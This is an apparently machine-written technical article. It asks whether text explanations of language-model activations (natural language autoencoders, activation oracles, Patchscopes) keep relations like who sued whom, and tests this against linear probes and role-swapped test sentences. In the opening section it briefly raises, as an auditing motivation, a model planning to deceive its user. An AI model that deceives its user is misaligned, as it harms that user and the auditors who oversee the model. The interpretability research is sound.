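# Do text explanations of language-model activations keep relations, or only the words? Measuring what a verbaliser loses against a linear probe

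## Activations, probes and text explanations

A language model turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers, passes those lists through dozens of layers of computation, and converts them back into words only at the end. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the lists contain. Since 2024, several groups have built tools that take one of these lists and write a short description of it in plain English.

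Suppose the model has just read "Ana sued Ben" and the tool writes "a lawsuit involving Ana and Ben". The description names the right people and event but doesn't specify who sued whom, so it would fit "Ben sued Ana" just as well. The activations may not have recorded which of the two was the plaintiff, or the tool may have lost that information when it translated them into English. It is a hypothesis that such tools keep the words but lose the relations between them, and testing it requires a second way of reading the activations that does not go through English.

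An auditor who finds "user" and "deceive" in a description of a model's internal state cannot tell from those words who is deceiving whom. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same set of concepts describes a model that plans to deceive its user and a user who plans to deceive the model, and that only the first case counts against the model.

### Reading one property with a linear probe

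The model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes one vector, typically several thousand numbers long, for every token at every layer. Each of these vectors is called an activation.

These models read from left to right, so an activation can depend only on its own token and the tokens before it. The activation at "Ana" therefore can't depend on the verb or on "Ben". An activation can represent the whole event only at "Ben" or later, so a fair test has to use one from those positions.

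A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one stated property from an activation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give its general form:

ŷ = g(W h + b)

Here h is the activation, W and b are numbers that training sets, and g turns the raw result into a prediction. For classification g is usually the softmax function, which converts raw scores into probabilities. With a yes-or-no property W shrinks to a single row of weights w, one for each number in the activation, and the formula becomes

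p(Ana is the one suing) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The probe outputs yes when the weighted sum w·h + b is above zero. To train it, a researcher collects activations from many sentences about lawsuits, half with Ana as the plaintiff and half with Ben, and adjusts w and b until the predictions match the labels as closely as possible. If the probe does well on sentences left out of training, a weighted sum is enough to recover the property from the activation.

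A successful probe shows only that the information is present in the activations. Barez and colleagues stress that the model may never use this information, which can be left over from earlier processing. The probe result is still enough for measuring what a text tool loses, because that only requires showing that the information was there to describe.

The main drawback of probes is that somebody has to think of the property first and collect labelled examples of it. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a reason to want a more expressive method, because a probe returns probabilities for classes fixed in advance and the researcher may not know the classes. An auditor who doesn't yet know what a model is doing has this problem.

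### Patching an activation into a prompt

A verbaliser is a language model that receives an activation and writes text about it, called an explanation. Verbalisers differ in what other input they receive and in what, if anything, their developers trained them on.

Patchscopes needs no training. The researcher runs the model on a source text and stores one activation, then runs the model on a different prompt and replaces the activation at a chosen layer and position with the stored one. The model then generates text from that point. To find out what a model's activation at the word "CEO" encoded, Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a second prompt made of repetitions ("cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?") and patched the activation in at the question mark, to prompt the model to name what the activation encoded. A prompt such as "Tell me facts about X" can elicit a longer answer.

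The second run has no access to the source text, so whatever it produces about Ana and Ben must come from the one vector or from the model's guesswork. Guesswork is possible because, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues concede, the layers after the patch can add information that the activation never had.

Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, developed nearly the same method at the same time. Their prompt puts placeholder tokens in place of a user's message and begins the reply with "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". The activation replaces the placeholders, so the model summarises the activation as if it were the whole message. They noticed that the summary tends to add material that the activation may not hold. If the model writes "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may have held only Mount Everest, and the model may have added the rest as a likely continuation.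 So they score each word by how much less likely it becomes without the activation. A verb that joins two names may also be added this way, since a verbaliser that has written "Ana" and "lawsuit" may add "sued Ben" only because it is a likely continuation.

Chen and colleagues also ran an early comparison with linear probes. They used both methods to identify which of two states an object in a text-based game was in, and SelfIE did about as well as a probe trained on 100 examples. That is respectable for a method without training, but 100 examples is a small fraction of the full training set of 9,500.

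The weakness of patching is that the model was never trained to do it. Barez and colleagues note that moving an activation from one place to another can put the model into states unlike any that occurred in training, and that parts of the content may then be distorted or lost. If a patched explanation reads "Ana, Ben, lawsuit", we cannot tell whether the method reduced the sentence to a list of words or the model decoded the vector badly.

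### Answering questions about an activation

The obvious remedy is to train the verbaliser. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) does this with triples of an activation, a question and an answer. Each triple starts with a prompt that instructs the assistant to behave in some way, for instance to show a touch of triumphant hubris. The activation comes from the model's processing of that prompt, the question is about how the assistant writes its replies, and the answer follows from the instruction. Another language model writes the prompts, questions and answers, so the researchers can produce as many triples as their budget allows.

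Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened the training. An activation oracle is a verbaliser that answers questions put to it about an activation. Its input is a line of text with the number of the layer, one placeholder for each activation, and a question. At each placeholder, after the second layer, the oracle's own vector h receives the foreign activation v, rescaled to the same length:

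h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The training data contained about a million examples of three kinds. The first were Pan and colleagues' questions about instructions to the assistant. The second came from seven existing classification tasks, rephrased as yes-or-no questions such as "Is this statement true?". In the third, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens of the text before or after the activations, which requires no labels and so can use any text. Karvonen and colleagues varied the mixture for twelve combinations of model and test, and ten did best with all three kinds.

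We can ask an oracle directly, "Did Ana sue Ben, or did Ben sue Ana?", which makes it easy to compare with a probe as long as both get the same input. Oracles accept many activations at once, and one that receives the vectors for "Ana", "sued" and "Ben" has more information than a probe that receives only the vector for "Ben". The question also supplies the names and the verb, so the oracle only has to choose between two readings. Its answers are therefore evidence about whether a verbaliser *can* extract the relation, but much weaker evidence about whether a description would mention it unasked.

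### How a natural language autoencoder learns

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being asked a question about it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, present the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). The right description of an activation is unknown, so they train the verbaliser by judging whether the activation can be rebuilt from the description it writes. Anthropic's announcement for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes this as a round trip through text, using three copies of one language model. The first copy stays frozen and supplies the activations. The second becomes the verbaliser, and the third becomes the reconstructor, which turns an explanation back into an activation.

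The verbaliser's input is a fixed prompt for four or five snippets of text about a vector, in which the activation replaces the embedding of a special token. A second fixed prompt contains the resulting explanation and is the input to the reconstructor, which is the original model cut off after the layer the activation came from. The reconstructor applies a learned affine map (multiplication by a matrix, then addition of a vector) to its own activation at the last token of the prompt, and outputs the result as its estimate of the original activation.

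Plain copies of the model fail at this because the verbaliser has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word, and it produces nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut ordinary text off at random points and record the activation at the last token. Then they give Claude Opus 4.5 the same truncated text and ask it to list the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. They train the verbaliser to write that summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. Opus receives only the text, so its summaries are informed guesses about what the activation contains. The developers admit that this introduces unknown biases, and the summaries' style of short paragraphs with topic headings persists through all later training.

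After that the summaries fall away and the two models train on the round trip alone. The quantity to minimise is the average squared distance between the original activation h and the reconstruction from an explanation z:

L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²

AR is the reconstructor, and the average is over activations from a large body of text and the verbaliser's explanations of them. Both models are trained to lower L, but by different methods.

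The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. Its input is an explanation and its target is the true activation. Each training step adjusts its weights slightly to bring its output closer to the target.

The verbaliser is harder to train because its output is words, which can't be adjusted by small amounts to improve the reconstruction. It is therefore trained by reinforcement learning. In the open-model versions, it writes a group of different explanations for one activation. For example, it might write "a lawsuit involving Ana and Ben", "Ana has sued Ben" and "a dispute over rent". The reconstructor turns each explanation into a vector, and the reward is higher the closer that vector is to the original activation. Training then makes the explanations that score above the group's average more likely. The reward is for the explanation as a whole, and no person or model checks whether any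 sentence in it is true.

This objective does not require readable English. In early trials without the warm start, some runs began producing garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. The warm start is one safeguard against this. A second is a Kullback–Leibler penalty, which grows as the verbaliser's probability distribution over text moves away from the one it had after the warm start.

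Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E ‖h − AR(z)‖² / E ‖h − h̄‖²

The vector h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned this average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If guessing the average gives an error of 1.0 and the round trip gives 0.3, the FVE is 0.7. The warm start alone typically gives an FVE between 0.3 and 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 autoencoders, and from 0.38 to 0.71 for the autoencoder for Google's open model Gemma-3-27B. The Gemma run used sixteen H100 processors for a day and a half, or 576 processor-hours. Karvonen and colleagues needed 90 hours on the somewhat newer H200 to train an oracle for a model more than twice the size.

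It is tempting to read an FVE of 0.7 as "70% of the content made it into the text". The figure compares vectors, averaged over many activations, and has no entry for any particular fact. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, put the objection in general form: a good reconstruction shows that the text was sufficient to identify the activation, which is compatible with the text describing it wrongly. The developers' own results point the same way, if loosely. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than the other two throughout, yet its explanations came out best on four of five tests of how informative they were. (The underlying models differ, so this comparison proves little by itself.)

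The method has variants, and a tester needs to know which one they are testing. Chalnev's *Cycle consistent activation oracles* describes an independently developed method of the same type. Its explanations are at most 128 tokens long, and its warm start uses question answering and token prediction instead of summaries. Chalnev also compared it with linear probes. On film-review sentiment, a probe at the final token was right 88.5% of the time, while a language model that read only the explanation of that activation was right 72.5% of the time. This 16-point difference is a probe-verbaliser gap, which is how much better a probe recovers a property from an activation than a reader recovers it from the explanation.

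Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, report that auditors commonly use NLAs on models before release. Their improved version, for the open model Qwen3-8B, gives the verbaliser activations from 28 layers plus a weighted blend of activations from earlier tokens. Near the end of training, it also adds a reward for claims that another model judges true. Many scores went up. But this verbaliser may get the plaintiff's name from a layer or token outside the single activation that a probe reads, which would make the measured gap between them too small.

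### Free text and lists of words

Older tools for reading activations output single words. The logit lens takes an activation from an earlier layer and applies the model's final step, which converts a vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The Jacobian lens first multiplies the activation by a matrix that captures how, on average, a small change at that layer alters the model's final state, then applies the same final step. Both tools produce a ranked list of tokens. For an activation taken after "Ana sued Ben", the list might be "court, lawsuit, Ben, Ana, damages".

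A list of scored words cannot state who sued whom, however good the lens is. Dawlah and colleagues call the Jacobian lens's output a set rather than a structure, and they had to test by other means whether the activations behind it hold roles. The scores may well differ between "Ana sued Ben" and "Ben sued Ana", but no convention makes a higher score for "Ana" mean that she is the plaintiff. Even if the list included the word "plaintiff", nothing would attach it to either name. Sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a weighted sum of learned features, have the same limit if each feature stands for one concept and the reader sees only the list of features.

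A verbaliser produces English sentences, which can express roles through word order, prepositions, and words like "who" and "whom". When an explanation omits a relation, the text format is therefore not the cause, so it is worth testing whether verbalisers keep relations.

### What can become of "Ana sued Ben"

A content word names a thing, a property or an action. In the example, the content words are "Ana", "Ben" and "sued". A relation is a connection between named things whose truth depends on which thing fills which role. Suing is a relation in this sense, but being married is not, because "Ana married Ben" stays true if the names are swapped. The definition also covers causes ("the strike led to the shortage") and which property belongs to which thing (a red cube and a blue ball, as opposed to a blue cube and a red ball).

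"Ana sued Ben" and "Ben sued Ana" are a role-swapped pair, with the same content words but the roles exchanged. The table sorts some invented explanations of the activation after "Ana sued Ben".

| Explanation | Outcome |
|---|---|
| "Ana is taking Ben to court" | Relation kept |
| "Ben faces a lawsuit from Ana" | Relation kept |
| "a lawsuit involving Ana and Ben" | Flattened relation |
| "Ana has filed a lawsuit" | Dropout |
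| "Ben is taking Ana to court" | Reversed relation |
| "Ana is suing Ben over unpaid rent" | Relation kept, with a confabulation |

An explanation flattens a relation when it names both participants but omits how they are related or which of them fills which role. The table's example keeps the kind of event but loses the roles; "Ana and Ben" with no mention of a lawsuit would be flatter still. In dropout, the explanation leaves out an item, here Ben, as it might leave out any other detail. A reader of either text cannot answer "who sued whom?", so a test that uses only that question cannot distinguish the two failures. They still need to be explained differently, because dropout may simply result from describing a rich vector in a short text, while flattening would mean that the verbaliser had room for both names and still lost the relation between them.

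A reversed relation is worse for the reader than either, because it gives a definite but wrong answer. The order of the names doesn't show whether a relation has been reversed. "Ben faces a lawsuit from Ana" puts Ben first but still correctly says that Ana is suing Ben. A scorer therefore has to compare roles, not just strings of words.

The unpaid rent in the last row is a confabulation, a specific claim that the input contradicts or, as here, does not support. NLAs produce confabulations often enough that Anthropic advises users to read explanations for their themes rather than for single claims. A reader who follows this advice would take from an explanation that there is a lawsuit involving Ana and Ben, but not who sued whom, because that relation is a single claim.

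Verbalisers can also make the opposite error, keeping what happens in a text but replacing the people and objects. One of Chalnev's source texts was a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, but the explanation at one token was about a girl named Sarah giving away marbles. Chalnev describes this pattern as common.

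## Why a description could keep the words and lose the relations

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) learns by rebuilding activations, and a relation such as who sued whom may be only a small part of what it has to rebuild. An explanation could then omit the relation and score almost as well, even though a linear probe could still read it easily from the same activation. A simple model with invented numbers shows how this can happen.

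The argument applies only to verbalisers trained on reconstruction. An activation oracle is trained to answer questions, so if it lost relations, there would have to be another cause, such as training questions that are rarely about roles.

### A relation with 2% of the variance

Take the activation at the full stop, after the model has read either "Ana sued Ben." or "Ben sued Ana." Subtract the average activation h̄ and write the rest as a sum of three parts:

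h − h̄ = c + s·r + e

The vector c represents the content (Ana, Ben and a lawsuit), which is the same for both sentences. The vector r represents the relation, and s is +1 if Ana sued Ben and −1 if Ben sued Ana. The remainder e includes the style of the passage and the model's next-word predictions.

The variance of each part is its average squared length over many passages. Suppose the three variances add up to 1, with 0.70 for the content, 0.02 for the relation and 0.28 for the remainder, which is spread evenly over 1,000 dimensions. If an explanation conveys all of the content but only the content, the reconstructor can recover c, so the error is 0.02 + 0.28 = 0.30 and the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0.70. If the explanation also conveys who sued whom, the error falls to 0.28 and the FVE rises to 0.72.

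The probe has a much easier task because it only has to look along r. The length of r is √0.02 = 0.141, so the two cases lie 2 × 0.141 apart. In any one dimension the remainder has a variance of 0.28/1,000 and therefore a standard deviation of 0.0167. The separation between the two cases is

2 × 0.141 / 0.0167 ≈ 17 standard deviations

A probe with its threshold halfway between them would almost never be wrong. The reconstruction error adds up the remainder over all 1,000 dimensions, while the probe needs only one.

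In a real training run, the relation would be even harder to notice in the FVE, because most text isn't about one person suing another. If one activation in twenty held a relation of this size, an NLA that dropped all of these relations would lower its average FVE by only 0.001.

The result assumes that the remainder is spread evenly across dimensions. If it filled only 50 dimensions and r lay among them, the separation would shrink to 3.8 standard deviations, and the probe would be right about 97% of the time. The result also assumes that the three parts are orthogonal, so that changing the names does not also move the activation along r. If they are not, a trained probe can put less weight on the directions in which names vary, but it loses some accuracy.

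The model also uses one vector r for all names, an assumption for which Dawlah and colleagues give some support. They fitted a linear probe to role labels of +1 and −1, and its accuracy on full activations was close to perfect for held-out pairs of participants. But a language model might instead store each role as the product of a vector for the role and a vector for whoever fills it, and a linear probe might then find no single direction to read. Dawlah and colleagues therefore also tested quadratic probes.

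The 2% figure is a guess, but a tester can estimate the real share from role-swapped pairs. Half the average difference between the two activations in each pair gives r, and the squared length of r divided by the total variance gives the relation's share. The relation could matter to the model even if its share is small. The part of an activation that the Jacobian lens reads holds only 6–7% of the variance, according to the earlier work that Dawlah and colleagues build on, yet swapping one concept for another in that part decisively changes the model's output.

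### When stating the relation pays

The gain from 0.70 to 0.72 assumes that the verbaliser states the relation correctly. A wrong statement costs more than silence.

To see how much more, measure errors in units of the relation's own variance, so that ‖r‖² = 1. If the explanation doesn't mention who sued whom and both orders are equally common, the reconstructor's best estimate along r is zero, halfway between the two cases. The squared error is 1. A correct statement brings it down to 0. A reversed one puts the reconstruction on the wrong side, at a distance of 2, for a squared error of 4. If the verbaliser is right with probability p, its expected error is

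p × 0 + (1 − p) × 4 = 4(1 − p)

This is less than 1 only when p is above 0.75, so a verbaliser that gets the roles right two times out of three would do better to write "a lawsuit involving Ana and Ben".

That calculation is for a reconstructor that treats every statement as true. A reconstructor that has learned how often such statements are wrong can move only part of the way towards the stated side. If it moves by a fraction a of the length of r, the expected error is

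p(1 − a)² + (1 − p)(1 + a)²

The error is smallest at a = 2p − 1, where it equals 4p(1 − p). Omitting the relation still gives an error of 1, so the gain from stating it is 1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)². The gain is never negative, so stating the relation never hurts on average, but it helps little if the verbaliser is unreliable. At p = 0.6, the gain is 4% of the relation's variance.

| Probability of being right | Error if the reconstructor treats statements as true | Error if it allows for mistakes | Gain in FVE over silence, allowing for mistakes |
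|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.60 | 0.96 | 0.0008 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.005 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |

If the reconstructor treats statements as true, a verbaliser that often gets roles wrong should learn to leave them out, which produces flattened relations. If the reconstructor allows for mistakes, training slightly favours stating roles even when they are often wrong, which produces reversed relations. A test that counts only flattened relations would miss the reversed ones.

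Real reconstructors may begin as the first kind and turn into the second. During the warm start, the reconstructor trains on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which sees the text and presumably gets most roles right. It then trains on the verbaliser's own explanations, and regression pulls its estimate towards the average of the activations paired with a given statement. Along r, that average is exactly 2p − 1. The verbaliser might stop mentioning roles before the reconstructor has adjusted, and then neither model would be trained on them any further. This is a conjecture, and testing it would require a series of checkpoints from a training run.

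Once the reconstructor has adjusted, getting the roles right also increases the reward. At p = 0.6 the reconstructor moves a fifth of the way towards the stated roles, so the error is 0.64 for a correct statement, 1 for silence and 1.44 for a reversed statement. The difference between correct and reversed is 0.8 units, or 0.016 of FVE. Training can pick up this difference because it compares several explanations of the same activation. The incentive grows as the verbaliser improves. At p = 0.5 there is no incentive, because the reconstructor doesn't use the statement.

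A verbaliser that can read a relation reliably should eventually learn to state it, even if the reward for doing so is small. Suppose the other differences between explanations give their FVE a standard deviation of 0.05. A difference of 0.02 between 50 explanations with a correct relation and 50 without it is then two standard errors, and a training run samples far more explanations than that. The variance argument is much stronger for relations that the verbaliser reads badly, because the reward for stating them and the incentive to read them better are both close to zero.

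Fraser-Taliente and colleagues apply a logarithm to the verbaliser's reward. If the reward is minus the logarithm of the whole squared error, the break-even point with a trusting reconstructor moves from 0.75 to about 0.73. It moves further when the content suggests who did what. If the dog is the one biting in nine out of ten passages that mention a dog, a man and a bite, a reconstructor can guess the roles, and the error from omitting the relation drops from 1 to 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36. Stating the relation to a trusting reconstructor then reduces the expected error only above p = 0.91.

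### Other pressures in training

Explanations are short, with a limit of under 500 tokens in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' autoencoders. A lack of space cannot be why an explanation names two people but omits their roles, because "Ana sued Ben" is shorter than "a lawsuit involving Ana and Ben". It becomes a more plausible cause as the number of participants grows. Ten people form 90 ordered pairs, and a list of ten names takes far less room than an account of who did what to whom.

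The warm-start summaries are another possible cause. Their prompt limits each feature that Claude lists to about 5 to 15 words. It includes "logical/causal dependencies" among the suggested kinds of feature, but relations mostly disappear in the example that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues print. The source text is about a purge at the Korean court, in which War Minister Yi Jang-gon arrested a group of officials and then pleaded for ministers to be consulted before anyone was killed. The summary includes the arrests, their date, "factional conflict" and the fate of a man called Jo, but it omits the minister, so a reader can't tell who made the arrests. This is dropout rather than flattening, because one party is missing altogether, and a single example can't establish how common either is in the rest of the data. If the summaries do tend to omit roles, the Kullback–Leibler penalty would slow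 any later change.

Training also never compares an explanation with a false account of the same activation. Denamganaï (2026) makes this point in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* and conjectures that an explanation's information about whether a claim is true is bounded by how much the claim's subject matter contributes to the reconstruction error. If it contributes nothing, the explanation may carry no information about the claim's truth. The paper also reports an experiment consistent with this view, in which explanations from one released NLA were far more useful for identifying their activation than for separating true accounts of it from false ones.

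The squared error itself may be part of the difficulty. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) studies whether feedback on a whole distribution of activations can reward information that a single reconstructed vector misses. In the simple model above, it could. If the description includes the relation, a reconstructor that outputs a probability distribution can put all its probability on the correct case instead of splitting it equally between the two, which doubles the probability density at the true activation. This one-bit gain is the same whether the relation accounts for 2% of the variance or 0.5%, as long as the two cases remain well apart.

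The variance argument may be right, but *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that it is the whole explanation. The paper reports that directly rewarding true claims did not close the gap between what the activations held and what the verbaliser wrote, as it should have if a weak reward were the only problem. A larger reconstructor didn't help either, since one with 3 billion parameters did no better than one with half a billion. The paper attributes the shortfall to how the text is generated. However, its audit counted context words that the verbaliser stated correctly, so the result may not carry over to relations.

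### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld have a more general objection to reconstruction, which does not depend on how much variance a claim accounts for. They distinguish between picking out an activation and saying what it does. In their example, one clause of an explanation links the activation to apologetic words such as "sorry", and a second clause adds that the model is choosing a gentle way to break bad news. The first clause alone may give the reconstructor enough to rebuild the activation, so omitting the second would not lower the score. Replacing the second clause with a false one would not lower the score either, provided its wording led the reconstructor to nearly the same vector.

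The same could happen with "a lawsuit involving Ana and Ben". Few passages in the training text will mention these two people and a lawsuit, and fewer still will have a counterpart with the roles swapped. This explanation may therefore be enough to distinguish the activation from all the others, even though it omits who sued whom.

But the training objective rewards any detail that brings the reconstruction closer, even if it isn't needed to tell activations apart. This includes relations that carry variance. With the numbers above, and a reconstructor that treats statements as true, the correct explanation gets an FVE of 0.72, the flattened one 0.70 and the reversed one 0.64.

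Šekrst and Geld concede in a footnote that descriptive words can affect the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had edited explanations, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" in one case and "rewarded" with "penalized" in another, and the reconstructed vector changed enough to alter the model's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld answer that the score depends only on how the words change the vector, not on whether they are true.

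The distinction between a statement that is true and one that improves the reconstruction matters less for who sued whom than for their own example. If the activation records that Ana is the plaintiff, the true statement moves the reconstruction towards the activation and the reversed statement moves it away. Their argument is strongest for claims about the purpose of an internal state, and they themselves count claims about the input text as identifying.

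The reply holds only if the reconstructor produces different vectors for "Ana sued Ben" and "Ben sued Ana". If the vectors were the same, stating the relation would not increase the reward, however much variance it accounted for. The edits to "rabbit" and "rewarded" don't show whether the vectors differ, because each edit replaced one content word with another and left the roles unchanged.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from explanations and measured the change in reconstruction error. Deleting true claims raised the error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text raised it more than deleting unrelated false ones. Both trends were noisy. The share of false claims stayed roughly flat over training, although a reward that favours true claims might have been expected to reduce it. Šekrst and Geld take these results as a sign that the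 reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the text. A reversed relation would be hard for such a reconstructor to distinguish from the correct one, because it contains all the right words.

### The precedent in image–text models

Researchers had a similar debate about models that match images with captions. The best known of these models, CLIP, has one encoder that turns images into vectors and another that does the same for captions. Contrastive training increases the similarity between an image's vector and its own caption's vector, and decreases the similarity between the image's vector and those of the other captions in the batch.

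Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, tested whether four models could choose the correct caption for each of nearly 24,000 images. Each image had two captions, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse", so guessing would give 50%. CLIP scored 63% and Flava scored 25%. BLIP did better on spatial relations (66%) than on verbs (56%), and gave "the grass is eating the horse" a probability of 81%.

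These models had done well on the standard test, which was to retrieve the right caption for an image from a large collection. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words in the captions, most of the models did almost as well as before. A collection rarely contains two captions with the same words in different roles, so a model can find the right one by its words alone. Contrastive training also rarely includes such pairs, and the researchers argued that models could therefore do well in training while ignoring word order. When they added captions with swapped words to CLIP's training as wrong answers, its score on relations rose from 63% to 81%.

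That left open whether CLIP's vectors lacked the relations or the matching failed to use them. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) applied linear probes to each encoder separately. Each scene contained two objects, such as a red cube and a blue sphere, and the probe predicted an attribute of one object, such as its colour. On combinations absent from its training data, the probe was right 95–99% of the time from the image vector and 99–100% from the caption vector. Yet CLIP picked the right caption over one with the attributes swapped only 50–58% of the time, close to chance.

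The researchers then multiplied the caption vectors by a single matrix. They trained the matrix with exchanged captions and left both encoders unchanged. Accuracy at choosing the correct caption rose to between 94% and 97%. A version trained on ordinary photographs scored 82% on the earlier test with the horse and the grass. Much of the information was already in the vectors, but in forms that did not line up between images and text.

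Their control experiment is a reason for some caution about probes. They trained encoders to recognise which attributes were present without linking them to objects, yet probes on those encoders still reached 66% accuracy for images and 85% for text. In a scene with two colours, a probe that can detect both colours but not which object has which should be right about half the time. So either some of the links survived this training or the probes used another cue.

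CLIP's failure resembles the one suspected in verbalisers, in that a probe finds the relation in one format but a comparison across two formats loses it. The analogy is weak in several places, though. Contrastive training rewards a relation only when a competing caption tests it, whereas reconstruction gives at least a small reward for any relation that accounts for some variance in the activations and that the reconstructor can use. CLIP also generates no text, whereas a verbaliser starts as a language model that has learned to write sentences with subjects and objects, so it has a way to express roles that a similarity score lacks. Finally, Koishigarina and colleagues probed for which attribute belongs to which object, not for who did what to whom, which an encoder might store differently.

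The remedy may apply to NLAs better than the diagnosis does. Exchanged captions helped in both studies because they made the relation necessary for success, and Denamganaï suggests adding a similar term to NLA training that compares true accounts of an activation with false ones. If the false account were "Ben sued Ana", an explanation that mentioned only a lawsuit between the two would no longer be enough.

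## Checking that the activation holds the relation

An explanation can lose a relation only if the activation held it. A tester therefore needs a linear probe that recovers the roles from the same activation, and evidence that the probe responds to roles rather than to an easier cue, such as which name came first.

### Four sentences for each pair of names

The roles in some events, such as a dog biting a man, can be guessed from world knowledge. The test should therefore use reversible events, in which either participant could fill either role, and include both sentences of each role-swapped pair. A probe that responds only to the words, or a guess from world knowledge, will give both sentences the same answer and so get exactly one right.

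If the test included both "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", guessing from the words alone would be right only 50% of the time, even though dogs bite men more often than the reverse. Reversible events still matter for the later comparison with the verbaliser, because a verbaliser that wrote "the dog bit the man" for both versions would seem to have kept the relation in one and reversed it in the other, when it had guessed both times.

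Name order is still a giveaway, because the plaintiff always comes first in active sentences. Adding the passive voice breaks that link:

| | Ana is the plaintiff | Ben is the plaintiff |
|---|---|---|
| Active | "Ana sued Ben." | "Ben sued Ana." |
| Passive | "Ben was sued by Ana." | "Ana was sued by Ben." |

Ana comes first in both "Ana sued Ben" and "Ana was sued by Ben", but she is the plaintiff only in the first. A probe that uses only name order or only voice is therefore right half the time.

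A probe might read both cues, but a weighted sum can't combine them correctly. Let x be +1 if Ana comes first and −1 if Ben does, and let v be +1 for active and −1 for passive. Ana is the plaintiff whenever x and v are equal. From these two cues, a linear probe can compute only

αx + βv + γ

This total has to be positive for "Ana sued Ben" (α + β + γ) and for "Ben was sued by Ana" (−α − β + γ). The two totals add up to 2γ, so γ must be positive. The other two sentences need negative totals, which also add up to 2γ, so γ must be negative. γ can't be both, so if a linear probe classifies all four sentences correctly, the activation must hold something more than name order and voice.

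The probe may still be adding up cues from neighbouring words rather than reading a role. For example, "Ana sued" and "by Ana" both mark Ana as the plaintiff. The test set should therefore include a construction that is absent from training, such as "Ben faces a lawsuit from Ana".

Accuracy should be reported for each of the four cells, because a linear probe can get three of them right from order and voice alone. An overall score of 75% with one cell near zero suggests that the probe is using this shortcut. Another check is to train the probe on active sentences and test it on passive ones. A probe that has learned roles should do well, whereas one that has learned name order will get nearly every passive sentence wrong, so a score near 0% is more informative than one near 50%.

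The same design works for other relations. For causes, "the strike led to the boycott" pairs with "the boycott resulted from the strike", and each also has a version with the events swapped. For properties, "a red cube and a blue ball" needs a version that lists the ball first, so the probe can't succeed by matching the first colour to the first shape.

### Data splits and control tasks

All four sentences about a pair of names should be in the same part of the data, either training or testing. If they are split and "Ana sued Ben" is in the training data, a probe that has only memorised the answer "Ana" for these two names will get "Ben was sued by Ana" right in the test and "Ben sued Ana" wrong. Its score then depends on which sentences were put in the test. Keeping the four together ensures that the names alone give 50%.

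Testing on names that never occur in training is better still. A linear probe on an activation of 4,096 numbers can usually fit any labels on up to 4,097 examples, so perfect accuracy on a small training set is not evidence that the activation holds the relation. The four sentences in a set are also not independent. With 100 sets and an accuracy of 95%, the standard error is about 1.1 points if we treat all 400 sentences as independent, and 2.2 points if the sentences in each set succeed or fail together. Resampling whole sets gives a standard error that accounts for this dependence.

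Sometimes the same names have to appear in training and testing, for instance when the probe's answer is a name from a fixed list. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for memorisation. They gave each word the same random label wherever it occurred and trained the same kind of probe to predict that label. A probe can succeed at this control task only by memorising. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

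For lawsuits, the tester can label each of the four sentences about a pair of names by coin toss and reuse those labels when the verb changes, so that "Ana hired Ben" gets the same random label as "Ana sued Ben". The probe then trains on some verbs and is scored on others. If it reaches 95% on roles and 55% on the random labels, memorisation explains little of its success. If it reaches 90% on the random labels, the 95% on roles is weak evidence that the activation holds the relation.

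Another control is to run the probe on vectors that should not contain the relation. One option is the sum of the input word vectors, which is identical for "Ana sued Ben" and "Ben sued Ana", so any score above 50% on such pairs points to a mistake in the test set. Such controls can score well above the expected level, as happened with the encoders that Koishigarina and colleagues trained without links between objects and attributes.

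The model may misread a sentence, in which case its activation may not hold the relation given by the true label. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, trained probes to reproduce the model's own answers instead of the true ones. Llama-3.1-8B struggled to recognise subjective statements, yet a probe on its middle layers could approximately recover its wrong answers. For a role test, the simplest precaution is to ask the model who sued whom and exclude the sentences it gets wrong. Otherwise, a probe trained on the true labels may fail because the model misread the sentence, and a verbaliser that faithfully reports the misreading may appear to have reversed the relation.

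### Word vectors with and without roles

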